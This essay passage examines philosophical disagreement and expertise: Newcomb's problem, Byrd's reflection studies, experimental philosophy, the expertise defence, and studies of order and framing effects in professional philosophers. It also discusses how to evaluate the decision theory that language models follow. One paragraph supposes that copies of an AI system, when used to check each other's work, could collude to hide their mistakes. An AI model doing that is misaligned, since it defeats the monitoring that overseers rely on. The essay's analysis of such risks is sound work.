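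Dai's example therefore doesn't show what he wants it to show, but the split supports a weaker claim. If the problem has one right answer, at least 23 per cent of the decision theorists who chose a side in 2020 are wrong, and about 77 per cent are wrong if Dai is right. Among all the philosophers who chose, at least 44 per cent are wrong. These people are trained, and many have read the best arguments against their own position, but their ability has not been enough to make them agree.

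The camp with the wrong answer isn't necessarily reasoning badly. Both camps calculate correctly, but they disagree about which probabilities to use when working out expected value. Being better at calculating doesn't settle that, just as Penrose's skill at deriving conclusions didn't help him choose his premise. A far more able AI system would see at once that one-boxing has the higher expected value given the evidence and that two-boxing is better whatever the predictor did, but it would still need some way to decide which of these matters.

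### Two answers to two questions

One reply is that the two sides are answering different questions, so they don't really disagree. Two-boxers ask which act is best for someone already facing the boxes, while one-boxers ask what kind of person it is best to be, or which decision rule it is best to follow, when predictors are around.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate these questions. Suppose the predictor will examine you tomorrow, and today you can sign a contract that fines you $5,000 if you take both boxes. A two-boxer should sign, because signing will cause the predictor to expect one box and so to put in the million. Similarly, someone designing a machine to face the predictor should make it take one box, whichever theory they hold, provided the predictor hasn't yet made its guess.

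The philosopher Preston Greene has defended judging decision theories by their success. According to *Newcomb's Problem*, a book review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this test favours one-boxing when applied to people's dispositions to choose, even if both boxes are transparent. In the transparent version, the predictor puts in the million only if it expects you to take just that box after seeing the money. Someone disposed to do this gets the million but has to leave a visible $1,000 behind. Ordinary evidential decision theorists would take both boxes, because once they can see the million, their choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there. The predictor foresees this and leaves the million out, so they get only $1,000.

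The transparent version makes the difference between the questions easy to see, but it also shows why the reply doesn't completely dissolve the dispute. A person who sees the million still has to decide what to do. Some philosophers think the best disposition settles this, while others think it is irrelevant once the money is there, so they still disagree about the same question.

If the reply were completely right, nobody would have to be wrong about what to do, and the minimum of 23 per cent would no longer apply. But many able people would then have spent decades arguing with opponents who were talking about something else. That would also be a philosophical failure, though not the one Dai has in mind.

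### Reflection and philosophical opinions

Another way to look for the right answer is to ask what the most careful reasoners believe. The philosopher Nick Byrd tried this for other philosophical questions in *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike* (2022), which reports two studies with 594 and 705 participants. Across both studies, a little under half of the participants had a doctorate in philosophy or were working towards one. For the second study, Byrd recruited people through philosophy blogs, a mailing list and a website that pays people to do small online tasks.

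Participants gave their views on 19 questions from the PhilPapers Survey, with plainer wording for those without doctoral-level training. Newcomb's problem was not one of the 19. Participants also took tests of reflection. The first study used the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem. Many people already knew that problem, so the second study added 14 newer ones, most of them without arithmetic. For example, Ann's father has five daughters, and four are called Lala, Lele, Lili and Lolo. What is the fifth called? The tempting answer is Lulu, but the correct answer is Ann.

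In the second study, eight opinions correlated with scores on the new test strongly enough for Byrd to examine further. Byrd then checked which of these correlations remained after controlling for philosophical training, numeracy, skill in logic, open-mindedness, personality, age and gender.

| Opinion more common among reflective people | Correlation with correct answers | Still there after controls? |
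|---|---|---|
| God does not exist | 0.35 | Yes |
| The mind is physical | 0.29 | No |
| Politics should favour equality over libertarian principles | 0.24 | No |
| Science describes what the world is really like | 0.23 | Yes |
| What we think about depends partly on our surroundings | 0.22 | No |
| It is right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five | 0.19 | No |
| A name such as "Santa Claus" need not refer to anything real | 0.17 | Yes |
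| Being the same person over time is a matter of psychology | 0.17 | No |

Even the largest of these correlations is modest, and the three that remained are less reliable than they look. Byrd counted how many tempting wrong answers and how many correct answers each person gave, and put both counts into the same analysis. On average, people gave 3.85 tempting answers and 9.82 correct ones, which together cover nearly all 14 questions, so people who gave more of one generally gave fewer of the other. This makes the separate effects of the two counts hard to estimate. For example, giving more tempting answers and giving more correct ones both predicted the *same* opinion about names. In Byrd's first study, the correlation for that opinion ran in the opposite direction, perhaps because the question was worded differently.

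Even if all three correlations are real, they don't show that the opinions are true. Byrd suggests that scientific education may teach people both to check their first answers and to believe that science describes reality. Reflective people would then tend to be realists about science even if realism were false. Byrd also suggests that reflective people are more willing to question whatever those around them believe. In a religious country, this would make them more likely to be atheists, whether or not God exists. The link between reflection and atheism does vary between countries, but Byrd cites research that found a weak link in the same direction even in less religious societies.

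If we infer that a view is probably true because reflective people believe it, we are assuming that the habit of checking answers leads people to the truth in philosophy as it does in the bat-and-ball problem. Competence by default depends on nearly the same assumption, so the correlations can't be independent evidence for it. They are still some evidence if reflection helps even a little with philosophical questions, but nobody knows how much it helps.

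Byrd's results also show that careful people can agree about a case without accepting the same theory. Reflective participants were more willing to divert the trolley, but they were no more likely than others to accept consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Philosophers did somewhat better than other participants on the reflection tests but still disagreed widely on most of the philosophical questions.

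### Scoring ability separately from the theory

These difficulties matter for testing whether a language model can do philosophy. An evaluator who agrees with Dai might mark one-boxing as the correct answer to Newcomb's problem. A system that analyses the problem flawlessly and takes both boxes would then fail, while one that takes one box because it has seen many forum posts recommending it would pass.

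Caspar Oesterheld and his colleagues wrote a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems that avoids this mistake. It separates capability questions, which have a right answer that supporters of either theory can accept, from attitude questions, on which decision theorists disagree. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own* (2026), which studies cooperation between AI systems, gives examples from a question set of this kind.

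In one of the attitude questions, two exact copies of an agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One copy chooses first, and the other doesn't see the choice. Evidential decision theorists cooperate because a copy will very probably do the same, while causal decision theorists defect because their choice has no effect on the copy's.

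One of the capability questions is about Alice, who is about to play the transparent version of Newcomb's problem and could buy a sleep mask to wear while she plays. Whether she should buy it depends on how she makes decisions. Suppose she takes one box when she can't see inside but takes both once she sees the money, and the predictor will fill the boxes only after she has put on the mask. Without the mask she gets $1,000. With it she takes one box, the predictor foresees this, and she gets $1 million. If she always takes both boxes, the mask is a waste of money. Answering the question doesn't require deciding which decision theory is right.

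The line between capability and attitude questions is not always obvious. The paper also lists as an attitude question whether waking up late causes heart attacks if a single gene causes both. Most people would say the right answer is no. So whoever writes such a test still has to judge which disputes are open, and an evaluator with strong opinions might classify too many questions as capability questions.

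Even so, an evaluator learns more from separate scores for capability and attitude than from a single score. A low capability score means the system makes mistakes that both sides would recognise, and more training on checkable problems could plausibly reduce them. The attitude answers show which theory the system follows and how consistently. A system that cooperates with its copy but takes both boxes in the original problem may have a subtle reason, or it may be reacting to the wording. The evaluator can ask it to explain.

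A single similarity score that combines questions of capability with questions of theory can hide disagreement about theory. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own* measures how similar two systems are by how often they choose the same answer, which is about 34 per cent of the time for two systems that answer at random. Suppose half the questions tested capability and the other half tested which decision theory the systems favoured. Two systems that got every capability question right and disagreed on every question of theory would match on 50 per cent of the answers, well above chance, although they would behave differently whenever the theory affected the decision.

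Which theory an AI system follows could matter because developers can run many copies of it. Copies that cooperate because they expect each other to reason alike might work together well. But if developers use one copy to check another's work, the same reasoning could lead both to hide their mistakes. Developers would therefore want to measure a system's attitude as well as its ability, though they couldn't tell from either score which attitude is right.

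Trying to settle the matter by looking at which theory the most capable AI systems favour would face the same problem as Byrd's correlations. Systems trained on much of the same text could agree because that text favours one theory, and a company that rewards cooperative answers could produce agreement unintentionally. Their agreement would be better evidence if systems with different training reached the same theory and could give reasons that changed the minds of people who had disagreed.

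## The claim that philosophers are experts

Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, but nearly all of them agree about some other cases and treat those verdicts as evidence. The standard example comes from a 1963 paper by Edmund Gettier. A common view at the time was that people know something if they believe it, have good reason to believe it, and are right. Suppose Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so Smith concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in their pocket. In fact Smith gets the job and happens to have ten coins too. The belief was true and Smith had good reason for it, but most philosophers judge that Smith didn't know it, because it was true by luck.

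Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, call this use of case judgments the method of cases. A few philosophers deny that the judgments serve as evidence. They say Gettier gave a reason for his verdict, which is that Smith was right by coincidence. Their opponents answer that the coincidence is a reason only for someone who already judges that lucky true beliefs aren't knowledge. The opponents seem to be right, since it is hard to see what else supports the verdict.

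### The challenge from untrained people

In 2001, the philosophers Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich tested whether other people share these verdicts. They gave American undergraduates a story about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for years. Bob therefore believes that Jill drives an American car. He hasn't heard that thieves stole the Buick and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. About three quarters of the Western students said that Bob only believes that Jill drives an American car, while more than half of the students from East Asian backgrounds said that he really knows it. If such verdicts are evidence about knowledge, philosophers need a reason to prefer one group's verdicts over the other's.

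Later researchers with larger samples mostly failed to reproduce this result, which came from a study with only 23 students in its East Asian group. In 2017, Edouard Machery and his colleagues reported that most participants in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States agreed with the philosophers about Gettier's cases.

The broader challenge survived because researchers found variation elsewhere. In 2004, Machery and others asked students to imagine that Gödel had stolen his famous theorem from an unknown man called Schmidt. The students had to say whom people are talking about when they use the name "Gödel" and have heard only that he proved the theorem. Students in Hong Kong were more likely than American students to say Schmidt. In 2007, Nichols and Joshua Knobe found that judgments about moral responsibility can depend on how the question is described. People tended to say, in the abstract,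 that nobody could be responsible in a universe where earlier events settle everything, but they tended to hold a particular person responsible after reading about that person's behaviour in such a universe.

Knobe now doubts that such variation is widespread, and Stich and Machery reply that he understates it. Sytsma and colleagues note that the challenge arguably requires only that judgments about some cases be unreliable, because philosophers can't tell which ones by reflection alone. How many are unreliable still matters, though. Philosophers could carry on much as before if one verdict in fifty depended on irrelevant details, but not if half did.

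### The expertise defence as an argument

Many philosophers replied that the researchers had questioned the wrong people. The expertise defence runs roughly as follows:

1. The evidence that case judgments are unreliable comes from people without philosophical training.
2. Philosophical training makes people better at judging cases.
3. The improvement protects philosophers from the errors that researchers found in untrained people.
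4. So the evidence does not show that philosophers' case judgments are unreliable.

Later researchers challenged the first premise by testing philosophers. Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, point out that the other two premises are separate claims. Training could improve someone's judgment in general without reducing a particular bias.

Defenders also disagree about where the expertise lies. In 2007, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig argued that philosophers are better at answering from their understanding of a concept alone. A student who says that Bob "knows" may mean only that Bob feels sure, and a philosopher is less likely to confuse knowing with feeling sure. Williamson (2011) argued that the skill lies in the whole activity of assessing thought experiments and using them in theories, which requires careful attention to the details of a case.

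Defenders of this claim compare philosophers with lawyers and mathematicians. Law students learn to apply a legal category to imaginary facts regardless of whether they like the defendant. Many people without mathematical training would say there are more whole numbers than even numbers, but no mathematician would revise set theory because of a survey. These comparisons show that beginners' mistakes needn't discredit experts. However, a mathematician can correct the beginner by pairing each whole number with its double, so that neither list runs out first. Lawyers find out how courts rule, although a court partly makes the law by ruling. Philosophers have no comparable way to find out whether Smith knew about the coins.

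The two sides also disagree about who has to produce evidence. Williamson argued that the critics accept that philosophical training improves skills such as analysing texts, but have given no reason to think it works less well for judging cases. Egler and Ross answer that bias is so common in human judgment that we should expect it in philosophers unless someone shows otherwise. Neither argument can replace a test, but the critics' assumption seems safer, since the earlier evidence on myside bias and framing showed that reasoning well often doesn't protect people from bias.

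### Skill and prompt correction

The most influential reply to the defence came from Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?* They considered whether philosophical expertise might consist of better concepts, mastery of established theories, or practical skill with hypothetical cases, and found no good reason to think that any of these protects philosophers from the errors in question.

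Their main evidence came from psychologists who study expertise. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess players become much better than novices. Psychiatrists, financial advisers and people who make long-term political forecasts often do not, despite years of experience. The difference seems to be how quickly and how often they find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster who predicts rain learns the next day whether it rained, and gets this feedback thousands of times. A political forecaster may wait ten years for an answer and by then have forgotten why they made the prediction.

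In 2013 the philosopher Steve Clarke argued that philosophers have probably not acquired accurate intuitions, because they don't receive the clear, reliable and timely feedback that experts receive in fields where they have acquired them. Clarke's example is a nurse who senses that a patient is about to have a heart attack. The patient either has one or doesn't, and the nurse can learn from the outcome. A philosopher who judges that Smith, a character in a thought experiment, lacks knowledge gets no such feedback.

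Dai makes a similar comparison from his own career in *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (November 2025). As an intern in the cryptography department of a large software company, he reviewed a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output should look random to anyone without a secret key. Its inventor, who worked in another department, insisted on using it instead of an established one. Dai had no experience breaking such programs, but he quickly found a way to break this one, and the inventor gave up. This happens so often that cryptographers learn early not to trust their own confidence. They tell each other not to "roll your own crypto", meaning that nobody should rely on a new method until others have tried hard to break it.

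Philosophers rarely get such a lesson. A critic can usually show only that an idea has a strange consequence or conflicts with another popular idea, and its author can accept the consequence. Dai adds that philosophy has no agreed set of safe theories to use instead, so one commenter asked what the analogy amounted to. Dai replied that overconfidence is the default in both fields, as suggested by the many incompatible positions philosophers confidently hold. The comparison is more useful for explaining why philosophers stay overconfident than for showing that any particular theory is wrong.

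Clean refutations sometimes happen. Logicians found the gap in Penrose's argument, and Gettier's three-page paper persuaded most philosophers to give up a definition of knowledge. But the logicians had proofs, while Gettier's refutation worked because readers agreed with him that Smith, the man in his examples, lacked knowledge. For many topics, testing theories against verdicts about cases like these is the closest thing philosophers have to a decisive way of refuting them, so it matters a lot whether those verdicts are reliable.

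### Can philosophers improve without it?

Bach (2019), in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status …*, gives three replies to the argument from feedback. One is that psychologists studied the wrong kind of task. The experts in their studies predicted events, intervened to change them, or sorted things into categories that someone else had defined. Philosophers mostly build general theories, and Bach suggests that success there depends on qualities such as coherence, simplicity and how much a theory unifies.

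This is a better defence of philosophers' theories than of their case judgments. Deciding whether Smith knows, or whether pushing a man in front of a trolley is wrong, means sorting a case into a category, even if the category's boundaries are disputed. Philosophers' colleagues are also quick to point out contradictions, but consistency doesn't make a theory true.

Bach's second reply is that psychologists often call experts poor because a simple formula beats them, but this doesn't show that the experts are no better than novices. For example, a formula based on a prisoner's number of previous convictions, type of offence and violations of prison rules predicted who would reoffend better than Pennsylvania's four-step parole procedure did. In another study, expert stock pickers did worse than a formula but better than novices. Bach's point is fair, and it weakens Clarke's claim that philosophers'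 intuitions are probably inaccurate, but it gives us no positive reason to trust those intuitions.

The third reply is that experts can acquire some skills without direct feedback. In a study from 1972, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but the features they had recorded did, once researchers combined them in a formula. The doctors knew which features to look for but not how to combine them into an accurate rating. Bach thinks that philosophers similarly learn which considerations matter to a question. However, the researchers could tell that the doctors had picked the right features only because they knew when each patient had died, and philosophers have no comparable outcome to check their judgments against.

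Another of Bach's examples seems more relevant to philosophy. Novices tend to compare problems by their surface features, while experts notice a shared structure, and experiments suggest that people learn to notice it by comparing examples, without being told whether they are right. A philosophy student might learn in this way that the story of the ten coins, which is about a job, resembles one about someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. A beginner would probably lack this skill. It helps people treat similar cases alike, but Bach acknowledges that it gives no advantage if what they carry over from one case to the next is false.

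Bach also distinguishes being steady from being accurate. Chess masters sometimes miss the best move because an earlier problem misled them, but they still understand chess far better than novices.

### Several kinds of expertise

Egler and Ross think that both sides ask too general a question. Judgments about different topics come from different mental processes, so they are open to different errors. People readily say that someone knows something, but often take it back once they hear of a way the person could be wrong. The philosopher Jennifer Nagel explains this by a bias called epistemic egocentrism. Having thought of the possible error, we judge the other person as if they had thought of it too and ignored it. Judgments about trolley cases depend more on emotion and change with the order of the cases. A philosopher who has learned to allow for one of these influences may still be affected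 by the other.

Philosophers also use thought experiments for different purposes. Gettier used his to refute a theory. Newcomb's problem draws people towards two incompatible answers, and philosophers use the conflict to find distinctions they had missed. Other philosophers examine why a case produces its verdict, and sometimes conclude that the verdict is worthless. They may notice a bias that would have misled a philosopher using the same case to support a theory.

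Egler and Ross argue that researchers should therefore test the defence one practice at a time, and they describe one where they think it succeeds. A. J. Ayer argued that, since a straight stick can appear bent in water, we are sometimes directly aware not of the stick but of a "sense-datum", an object in the mind that really is bent. J. L. Austin replied that Ayer had neglected differences between "looks", "seems" and "appears" in everyday speech. Egler and Ross cite psychological experiments to argue that Austin's close attention to ordinary words protects philosophers from a particular bias in reasoning about such cases.

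Even if they are right, Ayer was a highly trained philosopher and still showed the bias. In this example, the protection came from a particular method, and a philosophical education wasn't enough. Dividing expertise into kinds therefore saves part of the defence but gives up the general premise that philosophical training protects people from error.

### What studying philosophy improves

Studying philosophy is associated with better reasoning. In 2010, Jonathan Livengood and his colleagues reported the Cognitive Reflection Test results of more than 4,000 people. Those with philosophical training were more likely to resist the test's tempting wrong answers than others with the same level of education. The researchers could not say whether philosophy had made people reflective or reflective people had chosen philosophy, and they recommended following students over time.

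Selection is part of the explanation. *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?* (Prinzing and Vazquez, 2024) found that students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course already scored far above the general population on a version of the test. It found no strong evidence either way about the effect of studying philosophy.

A year later, Prinzing and Vazquez (2025) had better evidence. In *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, they analysed records of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges and universities, including 4,843 who majored in philosophy. They compared students' scores on the admission tests for graduate school (GRE) and law school (LSAT), after adjusting for the SAT scores the students had when they arrived. Students also rated their own curiosity, rigour and openness to other views in surveys at the start and end of their degrees,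 and the researchers adjusted the later ratings for the earlier ones.

| Measure | Philosophy majors compared with others | Standardised difference | Rank of philosophy among majors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal | 573 against 540 | 0.48 | 1st of 57 |
| LSAT | 157 against 155 | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| GRE Quantitative | No significant difference | – | 30th of 57 |
| Habits of Mind (self-rated) | Higher | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
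| Pluralistic Orientation (self-rated) | Higher | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

The effect size of 0.48 makes the gain in verbal reasoning look larger than it is. Dividing the 33-point gain by 0.48 gives a standard deviation of about 69 points, which is probably the spread that remains after adjusting for SAT scores. GRE verbal scores as a whole had a standard deviation of more than 100 points, so the gain is about 0.3 standard deviations on that scale.

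Students who entered college with better verbal skills were also more likely to choose philosophy. Each additional standard deviation in SAT Verbal score went with 57 per cent greater odds of majoring in it. If scores follow a bell curve and few students choose philosophy, this means that philosophy majors started about 0.45 standard deviations ahead (the natural logarithm of 1.57). Selection therefore seems to explain at least as much of their verbal advantage as learning does.

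The adjustment for SAT scores is imperfect because the scores contain noise. If a tenth of their variation is noise, about a tenth of the initial lead remains after the adjustment, accounting for roughly five of the 33 points. Prinzing and Vazquez also checked whether only the best philosophy students take the GRE and LSAT, and found no sign of it.

A more serious problem is that the SAT has no section on logical reasoning, so philosophy majors may have started out better at logic in ways it didn't measure. They might also have improved faster than other students whatever they had studied. The self-ratings are even weaker evidence, because studying philosophy may teach people to value open-mindedness and so to say they have it. Despite these problems, studying philosophy probably does improve verbal and logical reasoning somewhat. A smaller study by Farieta and Delprato (2024) supports this.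 Among Colombian students training to be teachers, those who studied philosophy did better on a test of analysing arguments in texts.

These gains fit the argument from feedback quite well. A philosophy teacher can show students that an inference is invalid or that they have misread Kant, and the GRE and LSAT test the same abilities with questions that have right answers. But students may not get this correction consistently. Miranda-Vilchis (2025), in *Improving Teaching and Learning in Philosophy Through Process-Oriented Feedback*, argues that philosophy students receive feedback, but usually not on how they reason. None of the measures in the table tested whether students became better at judging cases like Smith's.

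A study at the University of Warsaw looked at case judgments more directly, comparing undergraduates in philosophy and cognitive science. According to Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?*, the researchers concluded that the significant difference between philosophers and other people is that philosophers have accepted the standard interpretation of certain thought experiments. If so, students who come to agree with their teachers about Gettier's cases may have learned the accepted answer without getting better at judging cases. As a reader of the site pointed out, though, undergraduates are far from being professional philosophers.

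Philosophical training also doesn't reliably change how people behave. In 2009, Schwitzgebel checked 32 academic libraries and found that relatively obscure ethics books were more likely to be missing than comparable books in other areas of philosophy. He and his colleagues later found that ethicists mostly behave much like other philosophers, for example in clearing up their rubbish after talks. Teaching on a particular question can have an effect, though. Students who studied the ethics of eating meat ate less of it afterwards. Carlsmith distinguishes being able to do good philosophy from being disposed to act on it, and these findings suggest that improving one may not improve the other much.

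### What could correct an AI system

Developers can give AI systems far more of the correction that seems to have helped philosophy students, since a program can check millions of logical inferences while a teacher marks a few essays a term. If the human pattern carries over, the extra correction should make systems better at analysing arguments. But it gives no reason to expect better verdicts on whether Smith knows, because the students improved on questions with answer keys.

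For the verdicts themselves, the most available substitute is agreement with philosophers, through either their writings or their grades. A system trained this way would soon learn to say that Smith lacks knowledge. But it would be in the same position as the Warsaw students, and it would learn any mistake that philosophers share as a correct answer. Agreement with forecasters is useful to a trainee because forecasters have already corrected their judgments by checking them against the weather.

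Developers could also reward the qualities that Bach thinks philosophers should aim for. A computer can score at least some of these qualities, since the philosopher Paul Thagard wrote a program called ECHO that measures how coherent a set of claims and explanations is. But coherence has the same weakness in AI as it has in people.

Egler and Ross's approach suggests a more limited correction, aimed at one known bias at a time. For instance, developers could ask a system whether someone knows where their car is, and ask a separate copy the same question after mentioning that thieves sometimes steal cars. If the answers differ, they have found the pattern that Nagel explains as a bias. They would still need a philosophical argument to decide whether to train it away, because some philosophers hold that the standards for knowledge really do rise when someone mentions a possible error.

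Dai would prefer developers not to depend on such choices. He suggests designing AI systems whose behaviour would be acceptable under every position that people now find plausible. A system that only follows human values might miss objective moral truths if they exist, and a system built to look for them could be disastrous if they don't. Somebody would still have to decide which positions are plausible enough to count, but that is easier than deciding which one is true. Dai isn't confident that anyone can design such a system. If it looks too hard, he wants researchers to say so to company leaders and governments, so that nobody adopts a plan with a hidden philosophical assumption.

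## Order and framing effects in professional philosophers

The expertise defence is a claim about professional philosophers, so the most direct way to test it is to give them the same cases as everyone else. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, a Harvard psychologist, did this twice, looking for order and framing effects.

### Changing the order

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared philosophers with academics from other fields and with people without an advanced degree. They recruited most of the philosophers by asking heads of philosophy departments to forward an invitation. Ninety-one participants had a doctorate in philosophy and named ethics as an area of specialisation or competence.

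Participants rated short stories on a seven-point scale from "extremely morally good" to "extremely morally bad". The stories came in pairs of three kinds:

- **Trolley problems.** In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy person into its path.
- **Moral luck.** One drunk driver hits a tree. Another, who drove in the same way, hits a girl.
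- **Action and omission.** One person snatches a life vest away from someone who is drowning. Another fails to offer a vest.

Philosophers disagree about whether the two stories in each pair are morally alike, but no well-known theory makes the answer depend on which story you read first. The order mattered anyway. In the trolley pair, participants gave Switch and Push the same rating more often when they had read Push first:

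| Group | Rated alike, Switch first | Rated alike, Push first |
|---|---|---|
| People without an advanced degree | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a doctorate and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The order of the cases mostly affects judgments about Switch. People tend to judge flipping the switch harshly if they have just condemned the pushing. Those who see Switch first often accept flipping the switch, but still don't accept pushing. Across all three kinds of case, the order effects were no smaller for philosophers than for anyone else, and if anything slightly larger.

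The researchers also used a version called Drop, in which someone flips a switch that drops the person through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. Drop and Push differ mainly in whether anyone touches the victim. About 83 per cent of philosophers rated the two alike, against 73 per cent of other academics. If physical contact makes no moral difference, as most people say when asked directly, philosophers were somewhat better at ignoring it. In that case, their training may have protected them a little from one irrelevant influence but not from another, which fits Egler and Ross's view that philosophical expertise comes in several kinds.

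### From verdicts to principles

Many philosophers explain the difference between Switch and Push with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good result is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. The person in Push dies as a means, because their body stops the boxcar. In Switch the death is a side effect, since the five would survive even if the side track were empty.

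At the end of the questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether using someone's death as a means of saving several people is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. Among philosophers who had read Switch first, 62 per cent said it was worse, which counts as endorsing the doctrine. Only 46 per cent of those who had read Push first said so. Non-philosophers' answers did not depend on the order, perhaps because many of them didn't connect the principle with stories they had read much earlier.

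The gap grew when the researchers ordered two pairs of stories, the trolley pair and a moral luck pair, to push in the same direction. Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) reports that 70 per cent of philosophers then endorsed the doctrine in one order and 28 per cent in the other. Among those with a doctorate and competence in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 per cent. Everyone had read all the stories by then, so the two groups differed only in the order in which they had read them.

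In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Regina Rini takes these figures to mean that the order affected only 42 per cent of philosophers. But 42 per cent is the minimum, because subtracting 28 from 70 gives the net shift, in which people who moved in opposite directions cancel out. In principle the order could have changed up to 98 per cent of the answers (70 per cent one way and 28 per cent the other). A figure near the minimum is more plausible, since it is hard to see why many people would have moved against the main direction.

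Schwitzgebel concludes that, in cases like these, philosophers use their skill less to apply principles consistently than to find principles that justify verdicts they reached in some other way. Another result supports this conclusion. In a version called Loop, the side track curves back to the main line, so the boxcar would go on to kill the five if the one person's body did not stop it. That person arguably dies as a means to saving the five, as in Push. Yet only 18 per cent of the philosophers who said that killing as a means was worse rated Loop worse than Switch.

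Jeremy Pierce, a reader of Schwitzgebel's post, objected that philosophers are supposed to look for principles that fit their verdicts. This is half of the method of reflective equilibrium, and observing it in an experiment doesn't make it a fallacy. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle adopted afterwards could still be true, and that the problem was how easily the order of the stories changed which principle people adopted. I think the reply is right as far as it goes. The method assumes that verdicts are evidence about morality, and a verdict that depends on reading order is weaker evidence.

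### The second study

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for conditions under which the order effect would shrink. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They invited academics from American departments that they had not contacted for the first study. Among the philosophers, 94 per cent had doctorates and 104 were professors who specialised in ethics.

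The researchers told a random half of the participants to reflect by considering arguments for and against their first reaction and thinking about how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. These participants had to wait 15 seconds after each story before answering, and could then take as long as they liked. The instructions slowed them down. Their median time on the first trolley story was 98 seconds, compared with 49 seconds for the other half.

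Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, on a scale where higher numbers are worse and 4 is neutral. The average rating of Switch was 3.2 (mildly good) when it came first and 4.2 (mildly bad) when it came second. The average rating of Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. Reflection changed people's verdicts, since 39 per cent of those who reflected rated the two stories alike, compared with 54 per cent of the others. But it did not detectably reduce the influence of the order.

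The finding about principles did not replicate. In the second study, 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after reading Switch first, and 62 per cent after reading it second. The margin of error excludes a gap as large as the first study's 16 points. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the second study, unlike the first, left out the moral luck and action-omission stories, included the disaster choices described below, and asked half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few to show whether the effect was still there.

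A different manipulation, whether philosophers read Drop or Push, did affect their view of a principle. The researchers asked whether harming one person face to face in order to help several is better or worse than doing it less personally. Of the philosophers who had read Drop, 32 per cent said that the personal way was better, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read Push. But the evidence that irrelevant details sway philosophers' principles is much weaker than the evidence that they sway verdicts, an effect that appeared in both studies.

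### Lives saved and lives lost

Participants also faced a choice that Kahneman and Tversky made famous. An unusual disease will kill 800 people if nobody acts. Programme A will save 200 of them. Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. B also saves 200 people on average (¼ × 800), so the choice is between a certain result and a gamble with the same average.

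Other participants read the same options in terms of deaths. Under A, 600 people will die. Under B, there is a one-in-four chance that nobody will die and a three-in-four chance that all 800 will. Each participant also saw a similar choice about a nuclear accident, with the opposite wording. The table shows how many people chose the gamble in whichever disaster they saw first:

| Group | "Die" wording | "Saved" wording | Gap |
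|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% | 40 points |

At least 47 per cent of the philosophers would therefore have chosen differently if they had read the other wording. The difference between the two gaps is small enough to be due to chance.

The psychologist David Mandel has argued that such choices may be reasonable. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that *at least* 200 will be, and "600 people will die" to mean that at least 600 will. On that reading, the certain option is better under the first wording and worse under the second, so switching is not inconsistent.

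Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave two answers to Mandel's reading. First, if the wording led people to read the numbers as "at least", it should have done so equally in the second disaster, but there the wording made less difference. Second, experts on framing effects presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact, so they should have shown a smaller effect, but they did not. The first answer is not decisive, because reading one version might have helped people see that the numbers in the next were exact. The second is better, although it relies on people's own reports of their expertise. An experimenter could test Mandel's reading more directly by writing "exactly 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that there may be other ways to interpret the effects as rational.

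Framing effects may also come from conflicting intuitions that don't waver. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes having three intuitions about such a problem at once: the safe option is right under one wording, the risky option is right under the other, and the answer can't differ between the two. At most two of these can be true, but each can be steady, like a visual illusion that persists after we know about it. If so, a philosopher could be familiar with the problem for decades and still feel drawn to both answers. Familiarity would help only if it taught the philosopher to overrule one of them.

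### Did any kind of expertise help?

Of the 497 philosophers, 77 per cent said they were familiar with trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, 40 per cent said they already had a stable opinion about them, and 20 per cent claimed expertise. The figures for framing effects were 62, 26 and 13 per cent. None of these groups showed detectably smaller effects than the remaining philosophers.

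The ethics specialists shifted most. Only 26 per cent of them rated the two trolley stories alike when Switch came first, compared with 56 per cent when it came second. Among all other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 per cent. This is weak evidence that specialising in ethics makes people less steady, because the difference between the groups was not statistically significant and the researchers made eleven comparisons of this kind. With about 50 specialists in each order, their true shift could be anywhere from roughly 12 to 48 points.

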